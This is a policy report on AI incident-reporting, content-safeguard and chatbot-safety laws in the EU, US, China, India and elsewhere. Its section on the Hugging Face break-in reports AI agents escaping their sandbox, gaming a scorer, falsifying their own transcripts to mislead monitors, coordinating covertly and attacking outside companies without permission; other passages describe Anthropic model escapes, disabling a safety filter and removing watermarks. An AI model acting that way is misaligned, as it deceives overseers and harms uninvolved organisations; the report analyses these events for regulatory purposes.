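Ranking emergency calls is one of the Act's high-risk purposes for AI. Suppose a system gives a heart attack low priority and the caller dies. The ambulance service learns of the mistake on 3 March but doesn't tell the provider until 8 March. An authority could count the ten days from 3 March, which would leave the provider only five days to report. The provider should therefore require its customers to tell it about such incidents immediately.

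If a quarterly review shows that the CV-screening firm's tool wrongly rejects too many older applicants, this may be unlawful discrimination and therefore a breach of fundamental rights law. The firm would have 15 days to report it after becoming aware of it, or two days if the problem amounted to a widespread infringement. But it is unclear whether the firm becomes aware of the incident when it sees the statistics or when a lawyer concludes that they show discrimination. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised the vague terms in the definition of a serious incident. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026.

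California's 15-day period starts from "discovering the critical safety incident", but the statute does not explain what counts as discovering one. Suppose an engineer finds faked logs on Monday and the company's lawyers take three weeks to decide that the incident qualifies. The company could argue that it discovered a *critical safety incident* only when the lawyers decided. New York's period starts when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. New York's rule is better because a company gains no time by postponing its conclusion.

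The first report can be short. California and New York require the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later, but neither law requires the developer to find the cause. Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report, but the provider must then investigate, and it may not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authorities. Signatories of the EU Code send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

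### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must break into software and retrieve a piece of data. To measure their full hacking ability, OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments. According to OpenAI's account, reported in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software libraries. They then moved through the company's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other methods.

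OpenAI later let outside investigators study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for ways to cheat, they discovered they could leave one another messages through the same internal service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, which began on 11 July.

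The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI said the models thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. METR's explanation is based on more detailed evidence, including about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. But the transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as "often-unreliable", to analyse them.

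Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI published its statement on 21 July.

### Which definitions the break-in met

The event clearly fails three of California's four tests. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the known damage is far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

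The fourth test, on deception, is less clear. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts and learned to make it look as if they had run a different command. About 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small-scale falsification. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but OpenAI ran the scorer, and false logs also mislead anyone who monitors the agents.

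California's law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED reports that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading is probably too broad, because OpenAI's evaluation, ExploitGym, was designed to test hacking.

A company would still have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A good argument that it did is that hundreds of agents worked together for days and attacked an outside company without permission. The arguments against are that the falsification was small and the agents were trying to pass a test. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence, so his answer should not settle how the state treats similar cases.

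The same uncertainty would have arisen under New York's law if it had been in force. Article 73 of the EU AI Act did not apply because the agents were not a high-risk system on the market.

The EU Code is the closest fit. OpenAI has signed it, and an attack on another company's servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days. The main doubt is whether the Act's research exemption covers the test. The exemption is a weaker defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 to partners in June. A developer that rejected the Code could also argue that the break-in falls outside the Act's own definition of a serious incident, which does not mention cyberattacks, because it may not have caused any of the listed harms.

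According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had contacted law enforcement and other government authorities, but this does not establish whether the AI Office received a report within five days. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the companies had already filed reports, those reports evidently left out important facts.

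### Anthropic's disclosures and other incidents

Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. As in OpenAI's incident, the model harmed organisations that had no part in the test.

By contrast, in an earlier Anthropic case in April, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. It succeeded, then built a route to the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked for. A law that exempts evaluations has to distinguish requested actions from unrequested ones, or a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happens during a test.

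Meta has also disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these cases. The German incident is the best evidence that voluntary disclosure is not enough, because the public first learned of it from journalists, about four months later.

### What authorities have received

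Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes California's confidential online portal for reports from developers and the public. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. California's first yearly summary is due from 1 January 2027 and New York's from 1 January 2028, so there are no official totals yet for either state.

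Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A low total in the first summary would not show whether companies are complying, because they may have had few qualifying incidents or failed to report them.

The public will not see the reports themselves, because both states exempt them from public records requests. California may send reports to the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, but CalMatters (2025) notes that these copies may omit what companies call trade secrets. The yearly summaries must be anonymised and combined, which is difficult when the laws cover so few developers. A summary of two incidents, for example, would either let readers guess the companies or contain too little detail to learn from.

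Some secrecy is justified, since a report may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed. That reason usually no longer applies once the flaw is fixed, but neither state sets a date after which it must publish the report.

### Near misses

The biggest weakness of the American definitions is that they mostly require physical harm. The authorities may never learn of a model that escapes and attacks another company but injures nobody, although the same flaw could cause a disaster next time. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators answered opponents of SB 53 by narrowing its incident categories so that most require actual harm.

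Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right, because that bill's definition included incidents that merely raised the risk of critical harm.

Defenders of the narrower law worry about excessive reporting. The Office of Emergency Services says that SB 53 was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. Reason Foundation praises the law for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms, but this reasoning also supports reporting an attack on a real company, since such an attack is a demonstrated risk.

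Legislators could add one narrow category for incidents in which a model gains access, without permission, to a computer system outside its developer's control. This would cover the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but not an ordinary theft of an AI company's emails. An escape that stayed inside the developer's own network would still go unreported, so legislators might need a second category for models that defeat their containment.

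### Duplicate reports and fear of liability

One event can require several reports. If a model escaped its developer's control and shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient died, the developer might have to report to New York within 72 hours, to the AI Office within two to ten days and to California within 15 days. The hospital might have its own duties under data protection and cybersecurity law.

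Legislators have partly addressed duplicate reporting. If a provider of an Annex III system already has an equivalent duty under other EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. California and New York may accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, although New York still requires a copy. The European Commission wants its approach to match the OECD's common reporting framework. A shared form would remove much of the remaining work, even if deadlines still differed.

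Fear of liability is harder to remove, because a report gives investigators a written account of what the company knew. New York's law creates no private right to sue over violations and lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that companies can also qualify their reports by explaining what was outside their control.

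Voluntary disclosure offers less protection. California sued OpenAI in November over the attack that the company had helped to make public, and other developers may conclude that silence is safer. METR acknowledges that, while negotiating what to publish, it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. It says this affected some of its editorial judgements, but it stands by its conclusions. Compulsory reporting changes the incentive because hiding an incident becomes a violation too.

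### Proposals for better reports

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It has also asked Congress for "clear incident-reporting rules" that would apply only to the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems. That limit would spare start-ups but also exclude a smaller company whose agent broke into a hospital.

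Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also ask how officials should sort the reports. Sorting will matter more if the state also collects reports of near misses, because a small office could overlook an urgent report among many minor ones.

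METR wants independent investigators to establish the root causes of such incidents. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. METR's investigation shows why this access should not depend on the company's consent. OpenAI set the dates and questions, could remove non-public information from the report, and excluded its response to the incident. METR could therefore explain in detail how the agents organised the attack, but could not assess whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

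## Preventing, labelling and removing prohibited content

Incident reporting is suited to rare events. An image generator without working safeguards can produce thousands of illegal images an hour, so content laws also try to prevent such images from being made.

A law can apply at four stages. The developer can train the model to refuse a request. Separate programs called filters can block a request or a finished picture. A mark can show that AI made the picture, and a platform can remove the picture after a complaint.

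| Stage | Main rules | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | EU ban on systems that make certain sexual images; China's safety standard | Provider |
| Filtering of requests and output | The same rules; India's 2026 rules on synthetic content | Provider, or the online service that offers the tool |
| Marking | AI Act, Article 50; Chinese and Indian labelling rules | Provider and deployer; in China and India also platforms |
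| Removal on notice | US Take It Down Act (on intimate images); India's 2026 rules; EU Digital Services Act | Platform |

China scores a model's refusals directly. The EU ban sets no score, and it owes its existence largely to one product.

### The Grok images

On 29 December 2025, the social network X began letting users edit photos with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users could take an online picture of a real person and type "remove her clothes", according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on using it to undress people on 14 January, according to Newswav.

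The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts over nine days, or 41 per cent, probably contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, which implies about 3 million overall, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

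CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 images appeared to show children. This estimate is much less precise, because it works out to only about 101 images in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging ages could put it outside that range.

Both counts measure sexualised images, not all of which are illegal. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not examine the prompts or original photos, or establish whether the people shown had consented. Some of the images showed people in bikinis. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all 23,000 images child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which the data do not establish. But even if only one in ten of the 3 million images was unlawful, Grok made about 300,000 unlawful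 images in 11 days.

Several countries blocked Grok, and Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. The European Commission, the British regulators Ofcom and the ICO, and Ireland's data protection authority opened formal investigations, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The Commission had still not decided its case in early December 2026. Vergnolle found that none of X's three yearly risk reports under the Digital Services Act assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

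### What the EU ban covers

The European Parliament approved the ban in June 2026, as part of the wider package of amendments, by 423 votes to 57. The ban took effect on 2 December. It covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material, including pictures of children who do not exist.

The person depicted must consent to the AI generation itself. Posing for a nude photograph does not count as consent to an AI-generated video.

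According to the European Parliament and Council's recitals, "realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, not the scene. The ban therefore covers a believable nude of a politician standing on the Moon, but not a cartoon. It also does not cover changing the background of an existing intimate picture, because this does not make the picture more revealing.

For adults, the ban covers only pictures that reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. It would therefore miss many of the bikini pictures that Grok made, though it would cover those with exposed buttocks, which count as intimate parts. Victims of the other pictures have to rely on data protection law, national image rights or X's duties as a very large platform.

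The amendment also prohibits use only by a *deployer*, which excludes private users. A teenager who makes a nude image from a classmate's photo at home probably falls outside the Act, so criminal law has to deal with that case. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, overstates the ban's scope by writing that it covers anyone who uses an app to make such images.

A breach can cost up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and there is no exemption for systems already on the market, as Cooley points out. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies therefore have to comply for at least five weeks without final guidance. Even the final guidelines are unlikely to settle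 every dispute, because the Commission describes its guidelines on the older prohibitions as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

### When a provider breaks the ban

A provider may not market a system in either of these cases:

- **Intended purpose:** the provider means the system to make the prohibited material. An app that advertises undressing people from their photos is the obvious example.
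- **Missing safeguards:** the system foreseeably and repeatably makes the material without significant technical modification, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

Recital 12 lists safeguards as examples, so a provider does not need all of them. Before release, a developer can clean the training data and train the model to refuse. During use, it can check prompts, classify and filter the output, restrict what users may do, detect abuse and act on complaints.

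Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. Article 5 itself is stricter and requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it. The difference matters for a filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts, because a user who keeps trying may still get through. A court would probably give more weight to the article, because a recital can explain a rule but not weaken it. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

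### Applying the test to a general image generator

Suppose a company runs a website where people make and edit pictures, mostly for advertising. The company does not intend to produce intimate images, but its model can draw realistic nudes and the site accepts uploaded photos. After Grok was used to make such images, the company could hardly call this misuse unforeseeable. Whether it may sell the product then depends on its safeguards.

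Say that the model refuses 95 per cent of abusive requests and an output filter catches 90 per cent of the pictures that result from the rest (the figures are invented). If the two safeguards fail independently,

chance that one attempt succeeds = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

A user who makes 50 attempts then has a chance of 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22 per cent, of getting at least one picture. If the site suspends accounts after five abusive requests, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent. Limiting attempts can therefore help as much as a better filter, unless users open new accounts. The real chances could be higher, because wording or a picture style that gets past one safeguard may also get past the other.

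"Demonstrably" means the company needs evidence. Testers could use photos of consenting adult volunteers and record how many attempts succeed. If 600 independent attempts all failed, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate for attempts of that kind was below 0.5 per cent. The company would also be wise to keep dated records of each bypass that users report and how quickly it fixed the problem.

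Under Recital 12, a company that makes intimate images for consenting adults, such as performers, should distribute its system in a way that lets it reliably collect and prove the depicted person's consent. A box that the user ticks to say "I have permission" would be weak proof, since anyone can tick it. Matching the photo to a live video of the person would be much stronger proof but would involve handling sensitive biometric data.

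### Open-weight image models

A company that hosts its own model can add a filter quickly. But once it has released the model's weights, it can't recall the copies, and users can delete any software it supplied with them.

The recital allows for this because corrective measures are judged in light of the release strategy, "such as open-source releases". A developer could fix its next version and ask hosting sites to withdraw the old one, but could not reasonably be expected to find every copy.

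Deciding what counts as a "significant technical modification" is harder. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, came with a safety filter that users could turn off by changing a line of code. That change is hardly significant, so a developer that relied on such a filter alone would probably break the ban. Retraining a model on thousands of explicit pictures looks more significant, although fine-tuning can be cheap and the text sets no threshold for it. The final guidelines should give examples.

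Cleaning the training data is the most durable safeguard for open-weight models, because users cannot switch it off. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a dataset of links that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. Removing such images is essential but may not be enough, because a model trained on other images of children and on images of naked adults may be able to combine the two.

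While legislators were still negotiating, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supported a ban but warned that it could harm open-source development. They argued that whoever removes a model's safeguards should be liable, and that the law should not ban systems whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass. The final text mostly follows this approach. A firm that removes the safeguards and markets the result is responsible for its own system, but the original developer can still be liable if the safeguards were easy to remove. This division is fair because it gives developers a reason to build safeguards that are hard to remove, but does not hold them responsible for every misuse.

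### Testing for images that are illegal to make

The method with adult volunteers cannot work for CSAM. A tester who gets a model to produce it may have committed a serious crime, even if the purpose was to fix the model. Developers therefore have a strong reason not to test their safeguard against CSAM, even though it is the most important one.

Under Recital 13, the ban on CSAM does not apply where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that a person had a lawful reason for the act. This exception includes legitimate "red-teaming and evaluation activities", in which testers try to defeat a system's safeguards to check that it complies. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from a network of hotlines that handle reports of abuse images, describes this as a limited defence that can cover *authorised* testing.

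But the recital does not create the defence, so a developer in a country whose criminal code has no exception for testers still risks prosecution. A developer that works in several countries needs to check the law in each. A revised EU directive on child sexual abuse could make national laws more alike. Parliament and Council reached a provisional deal on it in June 2026, but they still have to adopt it formally before countries change their laws.

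In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise specific AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce abuse images. Authorised testers would know in advance that their work is lawful, a certainty the EU's recital cannot provide. But small developers and university researchers may have to wait for authorisation or do without it.

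Britain also uses criminal law against those who make or supply nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the new offences.

Developers without legal protection for direct testing can use indirect tests. They can check whether the model refuses a prompt and stop the software before it produces a picture, or ask an authorised body to run their filter on known abuse images. They can also test separately whether the model draws realistic children and whether it draws adult nudity. These tests provide weaker evidence, because a refusal does not show what the model would draw if someone bypassed the refusal.

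### Who has to mark AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to add machine-readable marks that help software detect AI-generated content, and deployers to tell people when they are seeing a deepfake, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. If an advertising agency publishes a realistic fake video of an actor, the provider of the video generator must have marked the file, and the agency must tell viewers that the video is fake. If the work is clearly artistic or satirical, the agency can disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

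Providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for omitting machine-readable marks (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). According to Paul Weiss, the Commission's July 2026 guidelines advise that no single marking technique is likely to meet all the criteria, so providers will need to combine several. The Commission has published two free icons, one for content made entirely by AI and another for human work that AI has altered, but deployers may use other labels.

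China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, are more exact. Providers must add a visible or audible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it. The compulsory standard GB 45438-2025 requires the height of label text on a picture to be at least 5 per cent of the picture's shortest side. Providers can label a sound file with the rhythm of the letters "AI" in Morse code.

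Chinese platforms must then check for these labels. A platform labels a post as AI-generated if it finds the hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected AI-generated if it finds other traces. The three labels show viewers how strong the evidence is. Users can ask a provider for a file without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

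India amended its rules for online services in February 2026. Services that offer tools for making synthetic content must label the output prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social networks must ask users whether a post is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. The government dropped a draft requirement that visible labels cover at least 10 per cent of a picture.

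| Duty | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Provider | Provider | Service that offers the tool |
| Visible label | Deployer, for deepfakes and some texts | Provider, with a minimum size | Service that offers the tool, with no minimum size |
| Checks by platforms | Not required by Article 50 | Metadata and other traces | Users' declarations |

Marking images as AI-generated does little to reduce the harm from those covered by the EU ban. A label does not undo the harm to the person shown, and people who make abuse images can choose an open-weight model that adds no mark. Labels are more useful against deception, such as a fake video of a candidate, because a viewer who sees the label may not believe the video.

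### How well marks survive editing

Metadata is easily lost because a screenshot does not copy it and many platforms remove it on upload. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a marked AI-generated video to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description.

A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the picture itself. The developer changes many pixels very slightly to encode a string of bits (ones and zeros), which a detector later tries to read. Suppose the string has 64 bits and the detector reports a watermark if at least 50 are correct. Each bit in an unmarked picture has a 50% chance of matching, so the detector wrongly flags only about 3.5 unmarked pictures in a million.

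Editing damages some of the bits. If each bit is damaged independently, the chance of detection is:

| Share of bits the detector can still read correctly | Chance of detecting the watermark |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% |
| 75% | 34% |
| 60% | 0.2% |

Light damage to a watermark barely affects detection, but detection becomes much less reliable once the damage passes a certain point. Developers design watermarks to survive ordinary edits such as compression and cropping, but someone trying to remove a watermark can damage it much more than these edits do without visibly spoiling the picture.

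In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues added noise to watermarked pictures and had a generative model rebuild them. This removed 93 to 99 per cent of the marks made with RivaGAN, a fairly robust method, while ordinary edits removed no more than 3 per cent. Some newer watermarks are harder to remove because they change the layout of a picture instead of its fine detail. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner published UnMarker, a tool that cut detection rates to 43 per cent or less for every watermarking method they tested.

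A surviving watermark is good evidence that AI made or altered a picture, though an attacker who learns to copy the mark could discredit a real photo by adding it. A missing watermark is very weak evidence that a picture is real. Laws that require marks will therefore catch careless users far more often than determined ones.

### Removal deadlines

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, enforces both duties.

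| Law | What starts the clock | Time to remove |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Valid request about an intimate image | 48 hours |
| India's 2026 rules | Complaint about an intimate image, real or fake | 2 hours (formerly 24) |
| India's 2026 rules | Court order or government notice about unlawful content | 3 hours (formerly 36) |
| EU Digital Services Act | Notice of illegal content | No fixed number of hours, but the platform must act in a timely way |

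Removal cannot keep up with a generator that has no working safeguards. At CCDH's estimated rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would make nearly 23,000 in two hours and about 547,000 in 48 hours. The person shown must also find the image before asking for its removal.

Platforms can search for copies by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file. A simple fingerprint changes completely if someone crops the picture. With more tolerant fingerprints, platforms can recognise altered copies but sometimes match the wrong picture. Since the American law mentions only identical copies, a victim may have to send a new request for each altered copy.

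Deleting a post may not delete the picture. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that some pictures from deleted posts remained available through direct links. An authority checking compliance should test the direct link to the file as well as the post.

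Regulators can also try to stop people from getting the tools that make prohibited content. Stanciuc reports that on the day the EU ban began, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta to explain how nudification apps reach users through their services and what they have done about it.

### Did Europe need a new ban?

Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its service, and Vergnolle argues that Grok was part of that service or closely related to it. If the Commission cannot enforce the law in a case about child abuse images, it will find disputes over disinformation or addictive design much harder.

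Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann reply that the older law mainly addresses how content spreads on platforms, and that the ban closes a gap by making the companies behind the tools responsible for what they let people create. They are right about small nudification sites, which do not count as very large platforms and so never had to write a risk report. Vergnolle has the better argument about Grok on X, because the Commission already had the powers it needed and had not finished using them 11 months later.

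### Over-blocking and free expression

Strict filters also block lawful pictures. Suppose a generator receives 10 million requests a day and one in 1,000 is abusive. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others stops 9,900 abusive requests and 99,900 lawful ones, or about ten lawful requests for every abusive one. The people wrongly refused might include an art student who wants a nude study or a doctor preparing a leaflet on breast cancer.

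The European Parliament and Council answer that they tailored the ban closely. It does not cover art that does not realistically depict an identifiable person, medical uses or anything the person has agreed to, and it requires only reasonable measures from general-purpose tools. A provider can tailor its filter in the same way. If 5 per cent of requests involve a photo or the name of a real person, and these include nearly all requests for non-consensual images, applying the strict filter only to that 5 per cent would reduce the wrongly blocked requests to about 4,900. The provider would still need to filter every request for CSAM, because that ban also covers images of invented children.

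The reply is persuasive about the ban's wording but less so about how companies will behave. A provider risks a very large fine for blocking too little, but the ban sets no fine for blocking too much. China's standard limits wrong refusals, and the EU has no equivalent. The Commission could reduce overblocking by asking providers to report how many lawful requests their filters block.

Removal deadlines create a similar imbalance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has warned that people could misuse the Take It Down Act to remove lawful content. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith, but it gives the person who posted it no procedure for getting it restored. Supporters can reply that the Act covers only intimate images and that a request must be signed and state that the person depicted did not consent. Wrongly removing such an image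 usually does less harm than wrongly leaving it up. Congress could still add an appeal after removal, which would not delay help for victims.

India's three-hour rule is harder to defend. It applies to many kinds of unlawful content, including political speech that the authorities consider a threat to public order, and the three hours can start from the government's own notice. That is rarely enough time for a lawyer to examine a disputed post, so a platform will usually remove it before checking whether the order is justified. The limit for intimate images is even shorter, at two hours, but those are much easier for a platform to judge.

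## Protecting minors and people in distress who use chatbots

A chatbot can harm someone over a long conversation even if no single answer looks dangerous. A lonely teenager might talk to one for hours, grow attached to it and then mention suicide. According to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), two-thirds of British adults also use chatbots, and both children and adults turn to them for companionship. Some laws therefore regulate how a chatbot responds to distress, how long children use it and how often it reminds them that it is a machine.

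| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the chatbot must do | Records and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | In force since November 2025 | Detect talk of self-harm, refer the user to help, give regular AI notices | No routine report |
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | The same for self-harm; extra protection for known minors | Published protocol; yearly figures from July 2027 |
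| California SB 1119 | Signed on 10 September 2026 | Time limits for minors, alerts to parents | Safety plan |
| Australian codes | In force since March 2026 | Block sexual content or check ages; give crisis information | Answers to the regulator's notices |
| Chinese measures on human-like AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | Limit emotional dependence | Supervision in tiers |
| UK Online Safety Act | Covers some chatbots; consultation on the rest until 26 January 2027 | Reduce illegal content and content harmful to children | Risk assessment |

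### Detecting distress and referring users to help

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any "companion chatbot" that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for tasks such as customer service. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, it probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT, even if most people use them for school or work.

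A company may not let its companion chatbot talk to users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The company must publish details of the protocol on its website. New York requires a similar referral and "reasonable efforts" to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts, according to New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025).

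Neither law specifies how many cases the chatbot must detect. Software that looks for the word "suicide" would miss a user who writes that nobody will have to worry about them after Friday. SB 243 requires a protocol but does not guarantee that it works. This is less protection than Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer died by suicide, described after the bill became law. She said that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide, according to the Office of Senator Padilla.

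California's yearly report will reveal little about how well companies detect users in distress. Companies must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and describe their protocols, and the office will publish the data. But the report is allowed to include only these items, so it cannot give the number of users or an estimate of missed cases. If a company reports 50,000 referrals one year and 100,000 the next, readers won't know whether its detection improved, its users became more distressed or it gained more users.

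The laws also differ on who can sue. In California, an injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to the law firm Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards*.

### Australia, China and the United Kingdom

Australia's industry codes require companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information, and to either prevent sexually explicit output or check users' ages. Breaching a direction to comply can cost up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Its *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) explains that eSafety looks for failures in a company's systems and does not treat each child who sees prohibited material as a separate case.

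The regulator can also order a company to answer questions about its safeguards, with penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for failing to comply. It sent such notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI in October 2025. Most of the four relied on users to state their own age, according to CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online*. Nomi and Chub AI said they had no dedicated safety staff or moderators (MLex's *AI chatbots fail to protect children from online harm, Australian regulator says* (2026)). Companies could easily have left this out of a published protocol, so direct questions from a regulator are a valuable addition.

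China's earlier rules focused on content, but its April 2026 measures also address emotional dependence, particularly among minors and older people (IAPP's *China's new AI rules*). The December 2025 draft required services to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over the conversation if the user clearly mentioned suicide. It also required services with at least one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users to carry out a safety assessment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the draft's effect would depend heavily on whether "emotional interaction" covered only AI companions or virtually all chatbots.

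Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the internet or let users share content, but not standalone chatbots that do neither. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport acknowledges in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) that users of two equally risky chatbots can therefore have different protections. The government plans to close the gap with regulations in 2027. Newly covered companies would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including content that encourages suicide, or face fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

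Britain also plans to keep under-18s away from sexualised chatbots. In the foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the minister, Liz Kendall, calls this a world first. That claim is doubtful, since Australia's codes already require companion chatbots to block sexually explicit material or check users' ages.

### How chatbots answered in tests

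In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, Ryan McBain and colleagues tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answered 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk of each question, and the team asked each chatbot every question 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions with the highest risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those with the lowest. For questions between these extremes, how often the chatbots answered directly did not follow the clinicians' ratings. Gemini gave far fewer direct answers than the others, which reduces the chance of dangerous advice but could leave someone worried about a friend without basic facts.

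In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2025, Ryan Brewster and colleagues posed as adolescents and presented 25 chatbots with three kinds of health emergency. General assistants responded appropriately about 83 per cent of the time, and companion chatbots about 22 per cent.

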